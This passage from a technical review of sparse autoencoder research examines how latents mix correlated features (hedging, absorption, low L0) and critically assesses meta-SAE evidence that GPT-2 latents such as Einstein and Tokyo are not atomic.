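They also tried to repair the latents by penalising any overlap between a latent's direction and inputs that activated it below 70% of its recent maximum. This restored clean latents when feature 12 was the parent. When feature 6 was the parent, it produced five clean latents but none for feature 6. They have struggled to make the method work on SAEs for real language models, perhaps because the peaks overlap in those SAEs.

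Their last test used an SAE with a single latent. The parent was present on 30% of inputs, each of two children on 40% of those, and a fourth feature occurred independently. Instead of learning the parent alone, the latent combined it with both children and left out only the independent feature. Tied and untied SAEs gave nearly the same result, so the mixing was not absorption, in which the encoder and decoder differ. Matryoshka SAEs could have the same problem, because they rely on small nested dictionaries to learn clean general latents.

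### Hedging: too few latents in the dictionary

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, traced this kind of mixing to the reconstruction error. Take one latent and two perpendicular features of strength 1, and suppose the latent is active at a fixed strength exactly when feature 1 is present. The squared error is lowest when the decoder bias equals the average input without feature 1, and the latent adds the difference between the average inputs with and without it:

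$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{f}_1 + \big[P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)\big]\,\mathbf{f}_2$$

If the features are independent, the bracket is zero and the latent contains only feature 1. If feature 2 is more likely when feature 1 is present, the latent gains a positive share of feature 2, and if it is less likely, a negative share. The trained SAEs followed this pattern. In one test, feature 2 occurred on 20% of the inputs with feature 1 and never without it. The formula gives a share of 0.20, but the SAE learned about 0.25 because a real latent also fires more strongly when feature 2 is present, which raises the best share to 0.24. On inputs with feature 1, this mixture lowers the average squared error from 0.20 to about 0.15.

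A stronger L1 penalty stopped the mixing only when the features were positively correlated but could each occur alone. In that case, the mixed latent sometimes fired on feature 2 by itself, which increased the penalty. Mixing caused no extra activations in the parent-child and negatively correlated cases, so the stronger penalty made no difference. Adding a second latent removed the mixing for features that were correlated but not parent and child. For a parent and child, it replaced hedging with absorption.

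To measure hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, then added 64 latents to each and continued training. If an old latent contained part of a feature that a new latent represents, the old latent's decoder direction should shift along the new latent's direction. After they subtracted the shift along random directions, the remaining shift was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536. In one example, a new latent for CSS stylesheets in web pages most affected an old latent for "rel", an HTML attribute often used in links to stylesheets. The measure may not be specific to hedging, since a composed latent could also lose part of its direction once the dictionary has a latent for that part.

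Zhang and colleagues ruled out hedging in their SAEs for the small model Pythia-160M because the median cosine similarity between encoder and decoder was 0.94. That value is evidence against the kind of absorption seen in the first-letter experiments, but not against hedging, which changes the encoder and decoder in the same way and would also produce a close match.

### Too few active latents

Even a dictionary with enough latents can mix features if too few latents may be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso planted five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so that an average input contained two. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they started another SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the other four features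 gained a positive component of the feature they were correlated with. With negative correlations, the component was negative. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry could in this way contain a negative component of "Harry Potter".

They repeated the test with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. The SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the correct features. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixed but many were still correct, and at an L0 of 5 every latent was mixed. The SAE with an L0 of 5 still had a lower squared error (2.73) than the correct dictionary under the same limit (4.88). Researchers often choose between SAEs by comparing their reconstruction at equal L0, which in this case would lead them to reject the correct dictionary.

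The right L0 for language models is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared L0 values by how well classifiers performed with only a few latents as inputs. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, performance peaked at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The best L0 for GPT-2 small may well be lower than for these larger models, but a low L0 could still explain any mixed directions in the SAE by Leask and colleagues with an L0 of about 42.

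### Larger synthetic tests

Two studies from 2026 tested SAEs on more planted features, with some of the dependencies we expect in text. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) placed 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 belonged to parent-child trees, and there were also weaker correlations between features. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features. When each latent was used to detect its closest feature, the best SAE design reached an F1 score of about 0.88. Linear probes reached 0.974, so the activations contained enough information to do better.

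Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the strength of the weaker correlations. Stronger correlation generally improved reconstruction and slightly lowered the F1 score, as one would expect if latents mix correlated features. But the effect was modest, and recovery can also be poor when features are uncorrelated. Korznikov and colleagues found very low recovery of independent features in SAEs that still explained 71% of the variance.

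The other study found no merged pairs. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, planted 256 features in 64 dimensions and grouped some or all of them into parent-child pairs. In 200 training runs of SAEs with an L1 penalty, none recovered all the features, and none contained a latent close to a sum of two features. The typical feature had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with its closest latent. Doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of recovered features from 0.1% to 3.6%, more than any other change did.

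Plascencia concludes that trained SAEs may never reach the solutions that minimise the loss, even where theory predicts merged features. This is a problem for arguments that rely only on which solutions sparsity favours. But these SAEs were hardly sparse. Their reported densities correspond to 75 to 123 active latents per input, for data with only 64 dimensions and at most eight features present on average. SAEs for language models usually have far fewer active latents than dimensions, so the result may not apply to them.

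### Telling the mechanisms apart

Splitting a decoder direction into parts can show that it is mixed, but not why. Changing the dictionary width is more informative, because the expected effect depends on the mechanism. The entry on width for low L0 is an inference from how that mechanism works.

| Mechanism | Condition that causes it | Decoder direction | Effect of more width |
|---|---|---|---|
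| Composition | Features often occur together, and one latent for both is sparser than two | Sum of the features, with positive weights | Worse: more room for combinations |
| Absorption | One feature implies another, and the loss rewards sparsity | Specific latent includes the general feature; general latent stays clean | Worse: more specific latents to absorb it |
| Hedging | Correlated features and too few latents in the dictionary | Main feature plus positive or negative shares of correlated ones | Better: more features get their own latent |
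| Low L0 | Correlated features and too few active latents | As in hedging, but in nearly every latent | Little direct effect: the limit on active latents remains |

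## How does a meta-SAE break a latent into parts?

Researchers can look for the parts of a mixed latent in the SAE's dictionary, even though a language model comes with no list of planted features. If the Einstein latent has a "German" part, latents for Berlin or Bach probably have it too, so a search for directions that many latents share might find it.

Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues introduced such a search in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (August 2024). Leask and colleagues, a largely overlapping group, included it in their February 2025 conference paper.

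### The method step by step

A meta-SAE is an ordinary SAE with unusual training data.

1. Take a trained SAE and leave it unchanged from now on.
2. Treat each column of its decoder matrix as one training example. This step uses no text.
3. Train a second, much smaller SAE to reconstruct the columns from a few of its own latents, the meta-latents.
4. For each original latent, list the active meta-latents and their activations. This list is the decomposition.

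In symbols, the decoder direction of latent $i$ becomes

$$\mathbf{d}_i \approx \mathbf{c} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} g_{ij}\,\mathbf{m}_j, \qquad g_{ij} \ge 0$$

where $\mathbf{m}_j$ is the direction of meta-latent $j$, $g_{ij}$ is its activation on latent $i$, $M$ is the number of meta-latents and $\mathbf{c}$ is a bias that all latents share. Only a few of the $g_{ij}$ are above zero for any one latent.

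A meta-SAE's activations cannot be negative, so when hedging gives a latent a negative share of a correlated feature, the meta-SAE can represent that share only with a separate meta-latent that points opposite to the feature. The method also does not use the encoder, so it cannot distinguish a composed "blue square" latent from a "dog" latent that has absorbed "animal".

Every latent has equal weight in the meta-SAE's training, no matter how often it fires. A reader of the post by Bussmann and colleagues therefore expected meta-latents to be finer for rare concepts and coarser for common ones than the latents of an SAE of the same size trained on text.

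The meta-SAE has to be small, because with as many meta-latents as the SAE has latents, it could copy every column of the SAE's dictionary and decompose nothing. Levinson (2026), who trains the two SAEs together in *MetaSAEs*, explains that a small meta-dictionary cannot memorise individual columns, so it has to find directions that recur across the dictionary.

### The set-up on GPT-2 small

The original SAE has 49,152 latents and reads the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. It was trained on 300 million tokens of web text. The meta-SAE has 2,304 meta-latents, one for every 21 latents, and uses about four of them to represent each latent. An average meta-latent therefore contributes to about 85 latents.

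These 2,304 directions still outnumber the dimensions of the space they lie in, which has 768, by three to one. If any number of meta-latents could be active, the meta-SAE could reconstruct almost any direction exactly, so a good reconstruction is informative only because it uses so few meta-latents.

BatchTopK enforces the limit as an average over a batch of latents instead of a batch of tokens. The Einstein latent uses six meta-latents, while a general latent for the word "talk" used one in a related experiment.

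The post and the paper report different training lengths:

| | Post, August 2024 | Paper, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents per batch | 16,384 | 4,096 |
| Passes through the 49,152 latents | About 670 | 2,000 |
| Training steps | 2,000 | 24,000 |

The Einstein activations below come from the post and the variance explained comes from the paper, so they may describe different training runs. Bussmann and colleagues chose their settings after limited experimentation, partly by how interpretable the results were, so some of the meta-latents' interpretability may come from that choice.

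### The Einstein latent

Latent 11329 responds to references to Einstein, and six meta-latents are active on it. The last column shows the square of each activation, for a reason explained below.

| Meta-latent | Activation | Activation squared |
|---|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 | 0.096 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 | 0.090 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 | 0.044 |
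| Electricity and energy | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 | 0.036 |

Most of the list is what a person might write down about Einstein, but some of it is only roughly right. Einstein is known for relativity and quantum theory, not electricity. Bussmann and colleagues note that those fields are rarer concepts, and a meta-SAE with 2,304 entries may be too small to include them. The last entry is about the spelling of his name. A latent would have a part like this if it had absorbed "starts with E", as the "short" latent absorbed "starts with S" in the first-letter experiments.

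The activations also allow a rough estimate of how much of the latent these parts cover. Suppose the Einstein direction has length 1, the six meta-latent directions have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other, and each activation is the projection of the Einstein direction onto that meta-latent. Ignore the bias as well. The share of the squared length that the six parts capture is then the sum of the squared activations:

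$$0.31^2 + 0.30^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.21^2 + 0.20^2 + 0.19^2 \approx 0.37$$

Under these assumptions, the six parts account for about 37% of the vector. Their sum has a cosine similarity of about 0.61 with the Einstein direction. The remainder has a length of 0.79, which is longer than the part the meta-latents explain.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the meta-latents are at right angles to each other. If every pair had a cosine similarity of 0.1 and the activations were still the best possible weights, the share would be about 55% instead of 37%. Directions for science, astronomy and electricity could easily overlap that much, so the 37% is only an illustration.

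### Less tidy decompositions

Bussmann and colleagues describe some of their examples as slightly cherry-picked. They also show a few latents that they chose at random, and one of these responds to "parted" in phrases such as "parted ways". Its five meta-latents are:

- words for ending or stopping (0.35)
- phrases such as "iron out" and "ramp down" (0.27)
- words for a part or piece (0.27)
- words for crossings or boundaries (0.23)
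- terms for collaboration (0.18)

The meta-latents for ending and collaboration fit the meaning of the phrase. The one for "part or piece" fits the spelling of "parted" better than its meaning. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the meta-latent for crossings helps the model predict "ways", since it relates to words like "path" and "road". That is plausible, because a decoder direction both represents earlier text and affects the model's next prediction. But this also makes the decomposition easier to defend after the fact, since a meta-latent can count as relevant through a word's meaning, its spelling or the word that follows.

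By the same calculation, these five parts would capture about 35% of the direction, almost as much as Einstein's six. The share captured is therefore a poor guide to how convincing a reader will find the parts. The post gives the same five activations for another random latent, which responds to phrases like "sheet of" and "wall of", so one of the two lists may be a copying error.

The paper's meta-SAE also splits a latent for rugby into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R, and activities and actions in general. It splits a latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities. The cities may be there because Google, which develops Android, is based in California, but the decomposition alone is not enough to confirm that.

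Some meta-latents have no recognisable meaning. The most frequent one is active on 2% of the latents (nearly 1,000), more than ten times the average. Bussmann and colleagues think it may be an average direction for whatever the other meta-latents explain badly. If so, a meta-latent can be active in a latent's decomposition because it improves the reconstruction, without being a component of the latent's concept.

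### What 55% of the variance means

Across the whole dictionary, the meta-SAE in the paper explains 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions. With $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$ for the reconstruction of latent $i$ and $\bar{\mathbf{d}}$ for the average direction, that number is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i \|\mathbf{d}_i - \hat{\mathbf{d}}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|\mathbf{d}_i - \bar{\mathbf{d}}\|^2}$$

For comparison, the best four of 2,304 random directions in 768 dimensions capture only about 5% of another random direction, by a rough calculation. A meta-SAE trained on random directions would do somewhat better because it could adapt to them, but 55% is still strong evidence that the latents share directions.

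*MetaSAEs* treats a low reconstruction error as a sign that a latent lies close to the space spanned by the meta-latents. This must mean the space spanned by the few active meta-latents, since all 2,304 together can span the full 768 dimensions, which would contain every latent.

The other 45% could have several causes, and the method does not separate them:

- **Something specific to the latent.** Bussmann and colleagues write that Einstein is more than the sum of his meta-latents, and that the remainder may be unique to him. The latent would then have both shared parts and a part of its own.
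- **Further parts.** They also allow that the remainder may itself be decomposable. With about four active meta-latents per latent, weak parts drop out, and a concept that few latents share may not get a meta-latent at all.
- **Approximate parts.** One "German" meta-latent has to serve every latent with a German element. If the Einstein latent contains a slightly different direction, the difference ends up in the remainder.
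- **Noise from training.** Some of a decoder direction may be an accident of one training run, with no meaning to find.

Using more active meta-latents would shrink the remainder in all of these cases, so a better reconstruction would not show which one applies. Repeating the decomposition on SAEs trained from different random starting weights would at least help identify noise, because noise should change from run to run.

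The percentage also depends on the set-up. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports almost the same figure, 55%, for a BatchTopK dictionary of 36,864 latents, but its meta-SAE is a quarter of the dictionary's size instead of a twenty-first. The paper uses the figure as a proxy for how much information latents share, which is more cautious than reading it as the share of each latent that consists of simpler concepts.

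### How meta-latents get their labels

Meta-latents activate on SAE latents, not on text, so Leask and colleagues labelled them in two steps. First, they showed GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, texts that activate an SAE latent to varying degrees, and asked it to explain what the latent responds to. Then they took the SAE latents that activate each meta-latent, gave GPT-4o-mini the explanations of those latents with some of their top examples, and asked what the latents had in common. They used the answer as the meta-latent's label.

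An error in the first step can carry over into the second, because a label such as "German names, places and words" is a summary of other summaries. GPT-4o-mini will also probably generate a common theme for a group of latents even if they don't share one.

Researchers can check an ordinary latent's label against new text. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, gave a language model a latent's label and a mixture of passages, and asked it which passages activate the latent. A good label lets the model tell those passages from the rest. Leask and colleagues instead tested whether the labels of a latent's parts identify the latent's own label.

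In a test on 1,000 randomly chosen SAE latents, GPT-4o-mini received the labels of each latent's active meta-latents and had to pick that latent's explanation from a set of five. The other four explanations belonged to random latents. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. With 1,000 trials, the sampling error is about three percentage points either way. If GPT-4o-mini either recognised the latent or guessed at random, it recognised about two thirds of them.

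However, the labels were not independent of the answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote the meta-latent labels from material that included the correct latent's explanation but not most of the random latents' explanations. This matters little for a meta-latent active on hundreds of latents, but it could matter a good deal for one active on five.

### What random distractors leave untested

Four latents drawn at random from 49,152 will usually be unrelated to Einstein. If they respond to rugby, stylesheets, full stops and "parted ways", any one of the labels "science", "astronomy" or "German" is enough to pick the right answer, even if the other labels are wrong. The test therefore shows that a decomposition usually contains something relevant to the latent, but it gives little information about whether every part belongs there or whether the parts together describe only that latent.

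Similar latents would make better distractors. The Einstein latent's closest neighbours in the same SAE include latents for "physics" (cosine similarity 0.50), for famous scientists and philosophers (0.49) and for Edison (0.47). Edison is hard to tell apart from Einstein using the six labels, because he was also a prominent figure, worked on electricity, and has a name that starts with a capital E. Of the six, "German" most clearly favours Einstein.

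Tests on ordinary latents suggest how much the choice of alternatives could matter. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how well a description predicts whether a latent fires on a passage, using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. For randomly chosen latents in eight models, scores were 0.70–0.83 when the passages where the latent didn't fire were random. They fell to 0.64–0.71 when those passages were ones where a latent with a similar decoder direction fired. The task differs from the five-way test, but the comparison shows that random alternatives make descriptions look more precise than they are.

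The explanations may be too vague for a harder test. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) studied five latents with coffee-related descriptions in one layer of Llama 3.1. For each latent, they chose ten terms that fitted its description, such as "WiFi" for a latent about cafés and coffee culture. After they rescaled the activations, the matching latent responded most strongly to only two of the five sets of terms. If descriptions of neighbouring latents are this unreliable, a wrong answer in a harder five-way test could come from the descriptions rather than the decomposition.

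A score also needs a suitable baseline. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that latents from models with random weights can get interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. For the five-way test, one useful baseline would replace the meta-latent labels with the explanations of the latent's nearest neighbours in the same SAE. "Physics", "astronomer" and "Edison" would probably also be enough to pick out Einstein from four random alternatives, though none of them is a part of him. Leask and colleagues do not report such a comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 73% comes from finding parts and how much from finding related concepts.

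## Do meta-latents show that latents are not atomic?

Leask and colleagues conclude that latents are often not atomic, especially in larger SAEs. The argument has three steps:

1. A few directions that many latents share can reconstruct much of a latent's decoder direction.
2. People can recognise a meaning in those directions, and the meaning fits the latent.
3. So the latent consists of simpler units, which the language model itself uses.

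The 55% of variance explained supports step 1, and the 73% score in the matching test gives weaker support to step 2. These results are not enough for step 3, which requires that "science" be part of the Einstein latent, not just a broader category to which Einstein belongs. It also requires that the model use the science direction when it processes text about Einstein. A meta-SAE can't show whether the model does so, because its training data contain no text or activations.

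In their original post, Bussmann and colleagues claimed only that meta-latents were plausibly more atomic than the latents of the large SAE. They would not have been surprised if meta-latents were about as atomic as the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same width. They also did not suggest that a series of meta-SAEs, each trained on the one before, would keep finding simpler units.

### Small SAEs find similar directions

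One way to check the meta-latents is to look for them in an SAE trained separately from the large one. Leask and colleagues compared them with the latents of an ordinary 3,072-latent SAE trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. Many meta-latents have a close counterpart in the smaller SAE, with a cosine similarity above 0.7, but no such counterpart in the 49,152-latent SAE that they decompose.

For the Einstein latent, the six nearest latents in the small SAE respond to:

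- economics, mathematics or physics (0.39)
- science and scientists (0.39)
- prominent figures (0.37)
- Germany and Germans (0.31)
- astronomical terms (0.30)
- organisations such as WikiLeaks and Airbnb (0.29)

Most of these resemble Einstein's meta-latents. The last is irrelevant, and none corresponds to "words starting with a capital E". The latents nearest to the "parted" latent include those for "broke" or "break", words for detaching, words for escaping, and "cross". The "cross" latent makes "roads" a more likely next word, which fits the guess that the meta-latent for crossings helps the model predict "ways".

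The researchers then replaced every direction in the meta-SAE with the most similar direction from ordinary SAEs of 768 to 6,144 latents, and retrained only the encoder, which determines the parts used for each latent. The reconstruction was only slightly worse than with the original meta-latents. SAEs trained on the model's own activations therefore contain nearly the same directions, which is good evidence that meta-latents are not an artifact of the second round of training.

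It also makes it unclear why a meta-SAE is needed, since sparse regression, which picks a few latents of a small SAE and fits their weights, might do the same job. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge this in the post, and in the comments one of them expected many of the results to look similar. The reply was that a meta-SAE takes less compute to train than a small SAE and makes the number of parts easier to control, and that the post's main point was that latents are not atomic, which other methods could probably show too. That is reasonable, but those methods would all start from the same decoder directions, so their agreement would not help with step 3.

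One reader objected that a meta-SAE gives rare and common latents equal weight, and suggested sampling latents in proportion to their average activation instead. One of the researchers found the concern plausible and added that meta-SAE training also favors concepts that split into many latents, because one direction then helps to reconstruct all of them. The researchers had not checked either effect. The weighting probably matters little for overall reconstruction, since the comparison with a small SAE showed that directions from SAEs trained on text work almost as well. It could still change which concepts look like common parts.

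### The two dictionaries relate latents differently

Similar directions can produce different decompositions. Bussmann and colleagues built two graphs whose nodes are the 49,152 latents. In one, an edge joins two latents that share a meta-latent. In the other, an edge joins two latents that are both close to the same latent of the 3,072-latent SAE. They set the threshold for "close" so that both graphs had the same number of edges. The two graphs shared only 28.92% of their edges.

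Two unrelated graphs would share far fewer connections. An average meta-latent is active on about 85 latents, so all 2,304 meta-latents together connect about 1% of all possible pairs, which is also roughly the overlap we would expect by chance. The graphs therefore overlap much more than chance predicts, but most individual connections appear in only one of them. If one graph connects "Einstein" and "Bach" through a shared part, the other often does not.

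Some of this may come from how the edges are defined. A meta-SAE allows about four parts per latent, so similar directions compete and one may exclude another, which doesn't happen with a similarity threshold. A better comparison would use the same sparse selection for both dictionaries and include two meta-SAEs trained from different random starting weights. If those two shared only 30% or 40% of their edges, the decomposition of any single latent would depend partly on the starting weights.

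### Which is the part and which is the whole?

Leask and colleagues take the match with the small SAE as a sign that larger SAEs compose the latents of smaller ones. The geometry fits the opposite reading, that broad latents are approximately averages of narrow ones, almost as well. Suppose the six simple directions in the example of three colours and three shapes are perpendicular. "Blue square" is then exactly a weighted sum of "blue" and "square". But the average of "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle" has a cosine similarity of $3/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.87$ with "blue", and with ten shapes it would be 0.95. The sum is exact and has fewer terms, which suggests that the individual colours and shapes are the simpler units. That difference is hard to detect with four parts and 45% of the variance unexplained.

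Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, decompose latents in this opposite direction. They treat the latents of a 131,072-latent SAE as stand-ins for atoms and write the latents of smaller SAEs as sums of them. For example, one latent in a 4,096-latent SAE responds to the word "transform" and to a question about Autobots, the robots of the Transformers franchise. Its direction is a mixture of five latents from the large SAE: those for the word "transform", the general idea of change, the franchise, electrical transformers and combinations of geometric transformations.

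This does not refute the meta-SAE result. Peng and colleagues studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, instead of a language model's residual stream. They also assume from the start that the largest dictionary is the simplest, though they have some separate evidence for this. For 22 latents that respond to words beginning with "a" and a particular second letter, the median cosine similarity between pairs fell from 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the largest one, so the larger SAE's latents no longer seemed to share an "a" part. But the larger SAE also allowed 128 active latents per text instead of 64, so the extra width may not be the cause.

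Their account even allows for composed latents at intermediate widths. In a 2,048-latent SAE, the latent for words starting with "ab" was 0.85 times the "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the "a" direction. The GPT-2 SAE may be in a similar range. If so, a meta-SAE would correctly identify the parts of some latents, even if smaller dictionaries are not generally more atomic.

*SAE++* (2026) interprets almost the same procedure differently. In its system for models that process both images and text, a second SAE reconstructs the decoder directions of the first. The paper calls the first SAE's directions atomic and the second SAE's directions higher-level concepts, so that "barrel" and "drum" together form "cylinder". On this reading, "German" is a category that includes the Einstein latent, whereas on the other reading it is a component of that latent. How well the second SAE reconstructs the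 first SAE's directions doesn't show which reading is correct.

### Related meanings can look like shared parts

A reader of the post by Bussmann and colleagues doubted that a successful meta-SAE proves anything about whether latents are atomic. The reader argued that even an ideal dictionary might allow a small, somewhat inaccurate meta-SAE if leaving out rare events or properties added little error. One of the researchers replied that an ideal dictionary would have no structure relating its features, so there would be nothing for a meta-SAE to learn, but added that such a dictionary might not be possible or desirable.

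If having unrelated directions is part of what "atomic" means, as in the reply, then the meta-SAE result counts strongly against atomicity. But it might be useful for a model to give related features similar directions, for example because they lead to similar predictions. Suppose a large family of features all have a cosine similarity of 0.4 with each other. One direction through the middle of the family then captures 40% of the squared length of each member. The members share this component mathematically, but it is a part in the sense that step 3 needs only if the model also represents or uses it separately.

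A circular feature is an even clearer example. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which a cluster of GPT-2 latents formed a cycle on the names of weekdays. If the seven days lie on a circle in a plane, three directions at 120 degrees to each other are enough to build all seven, with at most two active for any day. A meta-SAE could then decompose the weekdays perfectly, but this would not mean that Tuesday is made up of two simpler days.

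*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that such crowding is common. In published SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, clusters of similar decoder directions have more members than the dimensions needed to capture 80% of their variation, with a median ratio of 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral-7B. Unrelated directions would give a ratio of about 1.25 to 1.5, so the excess is clear for GPT-2 and modest for Mistral-7B. The paper treats the clusters as a sign that several latents jointly describe one low-dimensional structure. But composed latents would also crowd together. The nine coloured shapes vary in only four dimensions, a ratio of 2.25, so these ratios are consistent with both explanations.

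Levinson accepts that the Einstein latent merges several concepts, and penalises latents that a meta-SAE can easily reconstruct. Even so, Levinson warns that too strong a penalty separates directions whose similarity reflects real structure in the data.

Bussmann and colleagues recognised this problem and described it using a distinction from the philosophy of concepts. On the containment view, a complex concept has other concepts as parts. On the inferential view, it is linked to them by inferences people tend to draw, such as from Einstein to physics. They sympathised with the containment view but did not commit to it. If the inferential view fits better, latents form a network of associations that can be circular, and the question of which are simplest may have no answer.

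### Interpretable latents from random networks

The second step relies on people, or another language model, finding the parts meaningful. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* gives a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from that. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on untrained copies of those models with random weights. For each SAE, a language model described 100 randomly chosen latents, and the researchers scored how well the descriptions identified the tokens that activate each latent.

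In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The trained version had a clearer lead in the smallest models. As a check, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so that the same word never had the same representation twice, and the scores fell to near chance. The scoring method can therefore detect a complete lack of structure, but it often cannot distinguish structure that a model has learned from structure already present in its input. Text already has recurring words and sparse topics, and random weights can preserve much of that structure.

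This undermines the inference from "interpretable" to "used by the model", but meta-latents can still be meaningful. Latents from the randomised models tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens and, unlike those from the trained models, did not become more abstract in later layers. A meta-latent for science or fame groups many different words. If the model's word representations were also random, "Einstein", "Edison" and "physics" would not be expected to lie near each other, so a meta-SAE should not find such a group. Abstract meta-latents are therefore better evidence of learning than those based on a single word. However, they would show only that the model has learned to represent related words similarly, not that it builds one representation out of the others.

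Korznikov and colleagues found a similar problem in SAEs of fully trained models. They started each decoder direction at random and kept its cosine similarity with that starting direction at 0.8 or above throughout training, so at least 64% of its squared length lay along a random vector. The latents' descriptions still scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an unrestricted SAE. Labels based on what activates a latent are evidently poor evidence of whether its decoder direction means anything. Meta-latent labels summarize those labels, so they are even less direct evidence.

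### Giving Tokyo the euro

Changing a part and observing the model's behaviour tests more directly whether the model uses that part. Bussmann and colleagues tried this with Tokyo, Paris and Cairo in an informal experiment based on RAVEL, a benchmark for changing one fact about a city while leaving others alone. GPT-2 small rarely generates such facts correctly, so they compared the log-probabilities of candidate answers, where a value closer to zero means a more likely answer.

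The 49,152-latent SAE has separate latents for Tokyo and Paris. The researchers first set the Tokyo latent to zero and activated the Paris latent in its place. They then made a finer edit by rebuilding the Tokyo latent from its meta-latents, leaving some out and adding one from Paris. The table gives the log-probability of the answer for Tokyo, then of the answer for Paris.

| Prompt about Tokyo | Answers | Unmodified | Whole latent swapped | Meta-latent edit |
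|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Japan / France | −11.15 / −16.93 | −19.30 / −9.99 | −12.29 / −13.27 |
| Language | Japanese / French | −9.56 / −16.40 | −14.14 / −9.86 | −12.21 / −10.87 |
| Continent | Asia / Europe | −12.41 / −14.85 | −14.61 / −13.31 | −13.14 / −14.38 |
| Currency | Yen / Euro | −11.20 / −14.97 | −13.24 / −12.35 | −13.27 / −11.50 |

Swapping the whole latent changed all four answers to those for Paris. The meta-latent edit changed only the language and currency, to French and the euro, and left the country and continent as Japan and Asia. If the Tokyo latent were indivisible, we might not expect an edit to change some of these facts without changing the others.

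The edit was less selective than the list of winning answers suggests. Japan was about 330 times as likely as France before the edit and less than three times as likely after it. The gap closed by 4.8 units, nearly as much as the 5.5 units by which the edit moved the currency towards the euro. Japan stayed ahead mainly because it started with a larger lead. The edit was still partly selective, since it produced 74% of the full swap's effect on language and 119% of its effect on currency, but only 32% of its effect on country and on continent.

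All of these answers are also very unlikely. Even "Japan" has a probability of about 1 in 70,000 in the unmodified model, if the figures are natural logarithms. The test measures how the edit reorders answers that the model would hardly ever produce. The researchers did not measure the edit's other effects on the model.

The meta-latents' labels only partly account for the result. The successful edit removed the parts for city references, names starting with T and references to Japan, leaving only one of Tokyo's original parts, for a spelling pattern at the ends of words. It also added a part for features of words in Romance languages, which is a sensible way to make French more likely. But the model continued to place Tokyo in Japan without the Japan part. The prompt still contained the word "Tokyo", so the model probably got the country from something other than the edited latent.

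A stranger case is a meta-latent for "-us", which was enough to make the model place Tokyo in France. This meta-latent is one of the parts of the Paris latent, although "Paris" does not end in those letters. Bussmann and colleagues considered an explanation based on the endings of capital cities' names and found it unsatisfactory. When a part's effect has so little to do with its label, the label may be wrong, or the edit may work for reasons unrelated to what the part represents.

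The researchers found these edits by trying every combination of the eight different meta-latents that the two cities have between them. Including or excluding each one gives 256 combinations, while four attributes that either change or stay the same allow only 16 outcomes. Trying every combination could therefore produce some selective edits even if the meta-latents had no useful meaning. Bussmann and colleagues listed four edits that worked and said many others could not be achieved. A firmer test would be to choose the edit in advance from the labels, then apply it to cities not used to choose it.

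Korznikov and colleagues show how well a search can do with arbitrary directions. They used a fuller version of RAVEL on Gemma-2-2B, in which training selects the latents to transfer from one city to another. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at preserving the rest. BatchTopK SAEs scored about 0.72 to 0.74 when fully trained, and 0.57 to 0.62 when their decoder directions were fixed at random values. The search had tens of thousands of latents to choose from instead of eight meta-latents, so it was more likely to find ones that worked by chance. But Bussmann and colleagues made no comparison with random or deliberately wrong parts, and three cities are too few to make up for the lack of one.

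The first-letter experiments by Chanin and colleagues are a better model for a causal test, because they used a separate probe to find the direction before looking for it inside a latent. Researchers could find a "German" direction in the same way and then remove it from the Einstein latent. If the model became less likely to connect Einstein with Germany but no less likely to connect him with physics, there would be much stronger evidence that the model uses the "German" direction as a part of that latent.

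### The control that is missing

The argument depends on how a meta-SAE behaves on a dictionary that has no parts to find, and two controls would test this. The simpler one would keep the labels of real latents, replace their decoder directions with random vectors that have the same overall pattern of variance, and rerun the entire procedure, including the matching test. If it still produced recognisable parts, the labelling method would be responsible. The second control would use the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained with fixed random decoders, since their latents fire on real text but their decoder directions were not learned.

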